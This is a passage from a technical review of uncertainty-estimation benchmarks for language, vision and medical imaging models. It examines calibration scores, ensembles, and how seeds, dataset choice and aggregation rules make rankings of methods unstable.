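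Of the four scores tested on long answers, only answer consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same final answer, was well calibrated. Stated confidence was high whether or not the answer was right, and P(True) was mostly close to 1. Claim-conditioned probability was too low because it multiplies a confidence for every token. Even at 0.99 per token, the product is 0.06 after 286 tokens and about three in 100 billion after 2,403.

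These results don't contradict the ones on function calls, because Müller and colleagues judged the scores by calibration and Ye and colleagues mainly by AUROC. The four scores for long answers also didn't include plain sequence probability.

Method names can also mislead. "CCP" usually stands for claim-conditioned probability, but in Kumar and colleagues' benchmark it is the share of sampled clicks that land close to the main one. This score led in six of the 12 commercial settings. It is closer to the answer consistency that worked for Müller and colleagues than to the token product that failed.

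Müller and colleagues also found that a model's training affects its token probabilities. When asked to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one letter, right or wrong, while the corresponding base models were mostly better calibrated. Among models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely kept their calibration, but gpt-oss and Magistral did not. A ranking of scores from one company's model may therefore not hold for another's, for reasons unrelated to the task.

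### Ambiguous images

Sampling several answers reveals uncertainty only if the answers differ. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that vision-language models can misread an ambiguous picture and then give the same wrong answer every time. Among wrong answers, semantic entropy was high only when the model's internal representation of the image was uncertain.

Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the image before each new answer. They group the answers by meaning, pick a typical answer $p_k$ for each group, and combine the groups' shares $w_k$ with the distances $d$ between them:

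$$U=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

For two equal groups at a distance of 0.8, the score is $2\times0.5\times0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The question stayed the same throughout because rewording it changed the answers more than the noise did, which meant that rewording measured sensitivity to the prompt.

On pictures designed to mislead, this raised the AUROC for the model Qwen2.5-VL from 0.535 with semantic entropy to 0.650. On the same images, the AUROC for Gemma 3 rose only from 0.660 to 0.665, so the gain depended heavily on the model.

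Their tables can also be used to check the pattern that Kumar and colleagues found. Three models have complete results for 12 existing scores on two datasets of questions about everyday photographs. Rank correlations calculated from those results average 0.75 between the two datasets with the model fixed, and 0.28 between models with the dataset fixed. The two datasets are very similar, which inflates the first figure. But in both studies, changing the model changes the ranking of the scores more than changing the dataset does.

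### Chest radiographs from other hospitals

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, adapted MedGemma, a medical vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to yes/no questions about chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a US hospital's collection. They tested it on new questions from MIMIC-CXR and on PadChest, a Spanish hospital's collection. They compared one adapted model with an ensemble of five that differed only in their random seeds. Lower is better for all the scores except accuracy.

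| Test data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One model | 80.6 | 0.109 | 0.399 | 0.060 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Ensemble of five | 85.7 | 0.092 | 0.304 | 0.030 |
| PadChest | One model | 91.4 | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.019 |
| PadChest | Ensemble of five | 72.6 | 0.078 | 0.521 | 0.130 |

The ensemble was better by every measure on the US images. On the Spanish images, the single model was far more accurate and its errors were easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.751, but the ensemble had the lower ECE. Monte Carlo dropout made almost no difference on either set, because it switched off only 5% of the small added component.

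This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it appears, because the five members' accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92% and the single model in the comparison was close to the best of them. A hospital that trained one model with an unlucky seed would have done much worse than the ensemble. It could not have used results on MIMIC-CXR to pick the good seed either, since the single model's 80.6% there was well below the best member's 87.2%. Sadanandan and Behzadan limit their conclusion to these configurations.

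*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports that "yes" is the right answer to 81% of the questions in a PadChest set of 861, apparently the same set used to test the ensemble. If so, always answering "yes" without looking at an image would beat the ensemble.

In a larger audit that cites this study, *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what a hospital can do if a model returns only a verdict. They ran three models on images from MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and OpenI, another US collection. The models judged six findings, such as a collapsed lung, both together in a written report and through a separate question for each. In total, the models produced more than 345,000 verdicts.

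Without a confidence score, a hospital can only estimate how often a given kind of verdict is right, for example "pneumothorax: absent". It checks a small sample against its own labels and combines the result with experience from elsewhere. In the Beta-Binomial method, $y$ of $n$ local verdicts are right, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like earlier right and wrong verdicts:

$$\hat p=\frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

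Suppose experience elsewhere suggests that 90% of verdicts are right, and this experience is given the weight of ten verdicts, so $\alpha=9$ and $\beta=1$. The estimate is then 0.73 if two of five local verdicts are right, and 0.48 if 20 of 50 are.

Yu and colleagues tested ten such estimators, treating each hospital in turn as the new one and giving it up to 200 checked verdicts. The Beta-Binomial method had a Brier score of 0.0853, and a logistic model fitted only to local labels had 0.0855. Changing the software version affected results by more than this difference. Among estimators available for both formats, the logistic model did best on written reports and the Beta-Binomial method did best on separate questions. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend neither as a default. Choosing an estimator by its results at the other hospitals gave a score of 0.1083, worse than always using either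 one.

Local checks were still valuable. In one case, experience from other hospitals suggested that 97.0% of the verdicts would match the labels, but only 60.2% did.

A model can also have a high match rate and still be useless. MedGemma's written reports on PadChest gave 21,862 verdicts on the six findings, and none of them was "present". Most still matched the labels because each finding occurs in fewer than 10% of the labelled images. LLaVA-Med, another of the three models, marked every finding absent in one format and present in the other.

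All these figures measure agreement with labels that software extracted from radiology reports. A human reader agreed only moderately with the labels, so the figures don't establish how often the models were clinically right. Tests that use the same dataset can also differ greatly. On PadChest, most of the right answers are "yes" in one study, while more than 90% of the findings are absent in the other.

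Some recent studies use the same scores on general and medical questions. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) covers three general question sets and one biomedical set. *GRAPHEVAL* (2026) includes 100 questions from US medical licensing exams alongside arithmetic, reading comprehension and graduate science, but it tests whether the reasoning supports the answer rather than whether the answer is right. Both use only text. None of the 2023 to 2026 benchmarks discussed here applies the same scores to general text, images and medical questions, so any comparison across all three has to combine studies with different models and different rules for what counts as right.

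## How much data a ranking of methods needs

Combining studies is only worthwhile if each study's ranking would stay much the same when the study was repeated. The ranking of the same methods can change with the training examples, the random seed, the test examples and the researchers' choice of datasets. Published error bars mostly cover the random seed, which is usually one of the smaller sources of variation. Some of the reversals and agreements in rankings between tasks could therefore be noise.

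### Seeds, samples and datasets

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of variation at a time, with 200 training runs for most sources. Their five tasks included CIFAR-10 and two text tasks for BERT. Drawing new training and test examples from the same dataset changed the scores most. New starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. Repeating the automated search for good settings produced about as much variance as new starting weights.

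Running more seeds can't make up for using a single split of the data. All the runs share the quirks of that split, so their results are correlated. If each result has variance $V$ and any two have correlation $c$, the average of $k$ results has variance

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,cV$$

With $c=0.5$, ten runs reduce the variance to $0.55V$. More runs cannot reduce it below $0.5V$, the variance two independent runs would give. Bouthillier and colleagues found a limit of about this size on the task where extra seeds helped most.

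A ranking is also less reliable when the test set is small. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. Among the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the median lead was 0.01 in accuracy, which is five images out of 500. Suppose that only the first of two models is right on 25 of the 500 images, and only the second is right on 20. If the models were equally good, the first would still lead by at least five images 28% of the time. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the split would be 200 to 160, and the chance of a lead of at least 40 images would be 2%.

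Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a lead of 0.01 needs a test set at least eight times the median size. They also estimate that the probability of a false claim exceeds 5% in 86% of the classification papers. They didn't have the models' individual predictions, so they used other data to estimate how often two models are right on the same images. Even 4,000 images may be too few if the images aren't independent, like the many tiles from six tissue slides in Mehrtens and colleagues' study.

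Few suites for uncertainty methods have enough datasets to measure how much the choice of datasets affects a ranking. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in a neighboring field, the detection of unusual records in tables. It ranks seven methods on random selections from 690 datasets, and also varies the seeds, settings and metric. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 benchmarks. The other two almost never did, so a lucky choice of datasets can put a decent method in first place but not a poor one.

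The choice of datasets and settings changed the rankings far more than the seeds or the metric did. With 100 datasets, a method's average rank typically varied by about 0.34 from one selection to the next, while the best and worst methods were only 1.51 ranks apart overall. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, far more than any of the uncertainty suites contain. Their finding that the metric matters little covers only two ways of scoring the same detection task, so it doesn't conflict with the large differences between error detection and calibration in Mucsányi and colleagues' results.

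### Six methods on small tables

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, studied how the training sample affects the ranking of methods. They compared a deterministic baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, mean-field variational inference, deep ensembles and conformal prediction on five regression datasets. One is synthetic, and the others include the concrete and energy-efficiency tables from the old UCI comparisons. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training samples, trained every method on each, and tested on a fixed held-out set.

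Their main metric is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for numerical forecasts. It compares the predicted cumulative distribution $F$ with a step at the true value $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf 1(t\ge y)\bigr)^2\,dt$$

Lower is better. For each training size, Zhan and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical model to the scores $s_{m,i}$ of method $m$ on training sample $i$:

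$$s_{m,i}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_m+\gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2),\qquad \gamma_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_\gamma^2),\qquad \mu_m\sim\mathcal N(\mu_0,\tau^2)$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's long-run average score. The term $\gamma_i$ allows for a training sample that is unusually good or bad for every method, and $\sigma_m$ is the remaining noise, which can differ between methods. The last part of the model pulls the averages slightly towards a common value $\mu_0$, most strongly for the noisiest methods. Fitting the model yields many plausible sets of averages. The share of sets in which dropout's average is lower than the ensemble's is the probability that dropout is better:

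| Training examples | Energy | Concrete | Yacht | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.45 | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | | 0.95 | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No single training size is enough to rank the two methods on every dataset. On Energy, the probability that one method ranks above the other fell from 1.000 with 50 examples to 0.019 with 200, so their order almost certainly reversed. On Concrete, the probability was 0.450 with 200 examples, so neither method was clearly ahead.

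These probabilities are about long-run averages, and a single experiment can easily produce the opposite ranking. On Energy with 200 examples, the ensemble's average CRPS was 0.090 and dropout's was 0.095, with standard deviations of about 0.01 between training samples. These figures imply that the ensemble would have the lower CRPS in only about 60% to 65% of comparisons using a single training sample, although it is almost certainly better on average.

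### The smallest difference worth reporting

Zhan and colleagues measure this problem with a minimum detectable difference (MDD). It is the gap between two methods' averages at which a new experiment would put them in the right order with probability $\gamma$, here 80%:

$$\text{MDD}=z_\gamma\,\sigma_{\text{pred}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{pred}}^2=\text{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$$

The variance term covers the remaining doubt about the two averages, and the other two cover the noise in a new run of each method. For 80%, $z_\gamma$ is 0.84. (Zhan and colleagues' appendix gives 1.28, the value for 90%, but their results fit 0.84.)

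On the synthetic data with 50 examples, $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ is about 0.0255, so the MDD is $0.84\times0.0255\approx0.021$. The observed gap was smaller, at 0.015, so dropout would come out ahead in a new experiment with a probability of about 72%, even though its long-run average is better with a probability of 1.000.

The 72% is also just short of a threshold that Bouthillier and colleagues had proposed. They call one method meaningfully better than another if it wins at least 75% of paired runs and the result is statistically significant. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing one run of each method missed about 75%.

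According to Zhan and colleagues, reaching an 80% probability takes at least 200 training examples. Repeating the experiment on four independent training samples of 50 and averaging the results would halve the noise and raise the probability to about 88%.

The study covers only small regression tables and networks with two hidden layers, so it gives little direct evidence about photographs or training sets with tens of thousands of examples. Its repeats also leave out some variation, because each dataset has one fixed test set, with only 93 rows for Yacht, and the training samples overlap. On Concrete, samples of 500 come from a pool of 721, so any two share about 69% of their rows. Truly new data would probably vary more.

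Some of the reversals may come from the training settings. On Kin8nm, the ensemble's CRPS got worse as the data grew, from 0.466 with 100 examples to 0.537 with 500. The deterministic network's 90% intervals covered at most about 20% of the true values on every dataset. An ensemble of such networks is a weak competitor, and better tuning might change the ranking, as longer training did for dropout on the UCI tables.

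SWAG had a more basic problem. With 30 synthetic examples, only 58% of its runs succeeded, and its published averages leave out the failures.

### Twenty-two drug-property datasets

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) used more datasets and far more repeats. Its 22 public datasets, with 475 to 13,094 compounds each, cover how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down drugs and whether the drugs are toxic. One of the eleven methods is LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The other ten are based on the same neural network. Five of these are single models, and the other five are ensembles of ten models, one ensemble for each type of single model.

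They split each dataset into five folds in ten different ways, keeping chemically similar molecules in the same fold so that the test molecules were reasonably new to the model. Each fold served once as the test set, and they repeated everything with five seeds, so each method has 250 scores per dataset and metric. They also recalibrated every method on data reserved for that purpose.

The table gives each method's average rank across datasets. "Performance" is the dataset's usual accuracy-type metric. The interval score adds the width of a 90% interval to a penalty for true values outside it. An asterisk marks methods that are clearly worse than the top-ranked method after correcting for multiple comparisons.

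| Method | Performance, 22 datasets | Brier score, 13 datasets | Interval score, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with dropout | 2.73 | 3.54 | 2.67 |
| Ensemble with Laplace | 3.20 | 5.46 | 3.44 |
| Ensemble with SWAG | 3.86 | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.20 | 4.54 | 6.00 |
| Ensemble with variational last layer | 4.73 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| LightGBM | 6.36* | 4.23 | 3.56 |
| SWAG | 7.32* | 7.38 | 7.78* |
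| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.91* | 7.69 | 5.67 |
| Laplace | 8.16* | 9.23* | 9.22* |
| Deterministic baseline | 8.70* | 8.38* | 10.33* |
| Variational last layer | 8.82* | 6.46 | 8.33* |

The ensemble with dropout has the best average rank on all three metrics, but the data don't distinguish it from the other ensembles on any of them. On the Brier score, they distinguish it only from Laplace and the deterministic baseline.

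The standard error of a difference in average rank shows why. For $k$ methods on $N$ datasets, if all the methods are equally good, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

With eleven methods and 22 datasets, the standard error of the difference between two methods' average ranks is exactly 1. After correction for the 55 pairs of methods, a difference has to be a little over three standard errors to be statistically significant. That is about three ranks with 22 datasets, four with 13 and five with nine. With five datasets it would be about seven ranks, out of a largest possible difference of ten.

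More repeats on the same datasets would hardly make the overall ranking more certain. Fredsgaard and colleagues found some real difference between methods for every dataset and main metric. The overall order is uncertain largely because different methods do well on different datasets.

LightGBM won on more datasets than any other method, in both performance and Brier score, yet its performance rank ranged from first to last. The choice of competitors probably explains some of these wins. LightGBM is the only method based on trees, so it wins wherever trees suit the data, while five similar ensembles split most of the other wins. It is worth trying for a chemist who has one property to predict, but someone who needs one method for many properties has better reason to choose an ensemble.

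Smaller experiments often put the wrong method first. With one seed and one test fold, the method with the best average rank matched the full study's leader in only 37% of cases for performance, 20% for the Brier score and 39% for the interval score. With the same amount of computing, running all five folds once gave a more stable ranking than running five seeds on one fold, which is consistent with Bouthillier and colleagues' results.

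The comparison may understate how well some of the neural methods can perform, because all of them used settings tuned for the deterministic network's point predictions. Some datasets also share compounds, so they aren't fully independent.

### Mean score, mean rank and consensus

To find an overall winner, researchers have to combine the results from different datasets, and the rule they choose can determine which method wins. The simplest rule averages the scores, as Plex did with its 193 metrics. A second averages the ranks. A third uses the ranking that contradicts as few of the individual results as possible. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) takes this third rule from voting theory, where it is called the Kemeny consensus.

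Here are invented negative log-likelihoods for four methods on five tasks, with ranks in brackets. Lower is better.

| Task | Method A | Method B | Method C | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.24 (3) | 0.22 (2) | 0.20 (1) | 0.30 (4) |
| Satellite images | 0.35 (3) | 0.33 (2) | 0.30 (1) | 0.40 (4) |
| Tissue slides | 0.29 (3) | 0.26 (2) | 0.25 (1) | 0.35 (4) |
| Product reviews | 0.62 (2) | 0.60 (1) | 0.75 (4) | 0.70 (3) |
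| Retinal images | 0.50 (1) | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) | 0.90 (3) |
| Mean score | **0.40** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Mean rank | 2.4 | **1.8** | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Method A has the best mean score because of one large lead on retinal images. Method B has the best mean rank because it is never worse than second. The consensus ranking is C, B, A, baseline, which contradicts seven of the 30 pairwise results, fewer than any other order. Method C comes first because it beats each of the others on three of the five tasks. It also has the most wins, but it does worse than the baseline on the other two tasks.

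Mean rank also has the drawback of depending on which other methods are in the comparison. Removing the baseline makes B and C tie at 1.8, even though their own scores stay the same.

Colombo and colleagues prefer ranks because a task with a large scale can dominate a mean score. Finding the exact consensus ranking can take too long with many methods, so in practice they order methods by the sum of their ranks, which gives the same order as the mean rank. In a simulation with 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the methods on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks was enough to put more than three quarters of the pairs of methods in the wrong order by mean score, while their best rank-based procedure withstood about ten reversals. But the simulation assumes that there is one true order and that the reversed tasks are errors. If methods rank differently on text and photographs, a robust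 overall ranking hides that difference.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) reports similar disagreements in real results from 19 image tasks. The leader by mean accuracy scored 68.0% and the runner-up 67.6%. Rescaling each task to a common range reversed their order, and neither lead was statistically clear. A model called Rotation was sixth by mean accuracy, more than four points behind the fifth, but about level with the third by mean rank. It did especially well on tasks about the position and layout of objects. These results concern accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to calibration scores.

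### Agreement by chance

Three methods have six possible orders, so a random order on a second task has a one-in-six chance of matching the order on the first. The other five orders have Spearman correlations of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1 with the first task's order, so a random order has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. Even an identical ranking of three methods on two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the order carries over, and the original Uncertainty Baselines table could provide nothing stronger across photographs, text and retinal images.

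Entrants in a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had to approximate the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The tasks included photographs, medical images and UCI tables, and the organizers fixed the network for each. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the results of the top three methods: ensembles of iVON networks, ensembles of SWAG networks, and a sequence of linked networks. When the methods are ranked by how often their predicted class matches the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference, their rankings on photographs and tables have a correlation of 0.5. When they are ranked by how far their predicted probabilities are from the reference, the two rankings are identical. The correlation between medical images and tables is −0.5 with either score. With only three methods, correlations like these often arise by chance, and the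 scores measure closeness to the reference, not calibration.

Perhaps more usefully, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that all the winning entries combined several different solutions, as a deep ensemble does.

Two rankings are less likely to agree by chance when they include more methods. The next table applies this to some correlations from earlier studies. The last column gives the correlation size that at most one in twenty pairs of random rankings would reach in the same direction.

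| Comparison | Methods | Correlation | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and ad clicks | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ovadia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 6 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Band and colleagues, US and Indian retinas, AUROC after 70% referral | 6 | −0.77 | 0.83 |
| Mehrtens and colleagues, training and unseen hospitals, strong shift | 8 | −0.52 | 0.64 |
| Tran and colleagues, sentence pairs and news comments | 8 | −0.65 | 0.64 |
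| Seligmann and colleagues, wildlife and satellite photographs | 10 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Seligmann and colleagues, comments and reviews | 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Only the correlation between results on wildlife and satellite photographs is clearly stronger than chance would produce. The others are near or below the significance threshold, and anyone who calculates dozens of such correlations should expect a few to pass it by chance. Kumar and colleagues have stronger evidence because they use 27 scores, so a correlation of only about 0.32 is needed, although many of their scores are closely related.

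If ten methods are a sample of all the methods one might try, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with an underlying correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. The lack of agreement between images and text in Seligmann and colleagues' results is therefore less conclusive than it looks. It appears in several pairs of datasets, but every pair uses the same ten methods.

These calculations assess whole rankings, but a difference between two particular methods can be well supported even when the full ranking is not. For example, mean-field variational inference leads dropout by 28 points on the Indian retinal photographs. This reversal is real for those trained networks, although six methods are too few to show that rankings generally reverse.

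### What a fair test of transfer would contain

A fair test would run every method on every task. With at least ten methods, the correlations between tasks would have some statistical power. With several datasets for each type of data, researchers could compare how well method rankings agree between photographs and text with how well they agree between two sets of photographs. Without the comparison between sets of photographs, a low correlation between photographs and text can't show that the type of data is responsible. Ideally, researchers would also test two kinds of network on each type of data, since earlier suites often changed the network along with the data. If a method failed to train, they would report the failure in the results table and rank the method last.

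Each method would get the same number of tuning attempts, using only data from the training source. One validation split isn't enough for this. In Fredsgaard and colleagues' study, tuning on one split led to the same settings as tuning on five in only about 19% of cases for LightGBM and 18% for the neural network.

The repeats would use new training and test samples as well as new seeds, and all methods would share the same samples so that the comparisons are paired. Repeats also show how consistent a task's ranking is. If repeated rankings correlate at $r_1$ on one task and $r_2$ on the other, two tasks with the same true order will show a correlation of only about $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both 0.6, a correlation of about 0.6 between the tasks is the highest to expect. In Liu and colleagues' two papers on SNGP, the calibration rankings on the same dataset correlated at only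 0.4.

Every task would use the same metrics, with accuracy and a proper score reported separately. Researchers would also need to agree on how to measure the similarity between rankings. For language models, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes a sensible approach, comparing rankings between datasets with the model fixed and between models with the dataset fixed. But it uses Kendall's $\tau$, which is based on how many pairs of methods keep their order and is usually smaller than the Spearman correlation.

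*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) instead reports Kendall's $W$, which measures the agreement among several rankings at once, and gives 0.78 for 17 methods across datasets. For $m$ rankings, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is

$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

A $W$ of 0.78 would mean an average correlation between rankings of 0.56 for two datasets and 0.76 for ten. $W$ can make weak agreement look strong because two uncorrelated rankings already have a $W$ of 0.5.

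Testing ten methods on twelve datasets with ten repeats would take 1,200 training runs. Trying 32 settings per method on each dataset would add 3,840, and ensembles would add more. The project would be large but probably feasible for small pretrained networks.

Finally, some datasets would stay hidden until the researchers had chosen their methods. Public test sets stop serving as unseen data over time. Fredsgaard and colleagues cite an audit of the leading entries on their drug datasets, which found that the public test sets had influenced the choice of models.

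With hidden datasets, researchers can also measure how much a user loses by trusting the earlier results, which is more practical than a rank correlation. In the invented table, Method C does best on photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. An eye clinic that chose it for that reason would get a negative log-likelihood of 0.95 on its retinal images, worse than both the best method (0.50) and the plain baseline (0.90).
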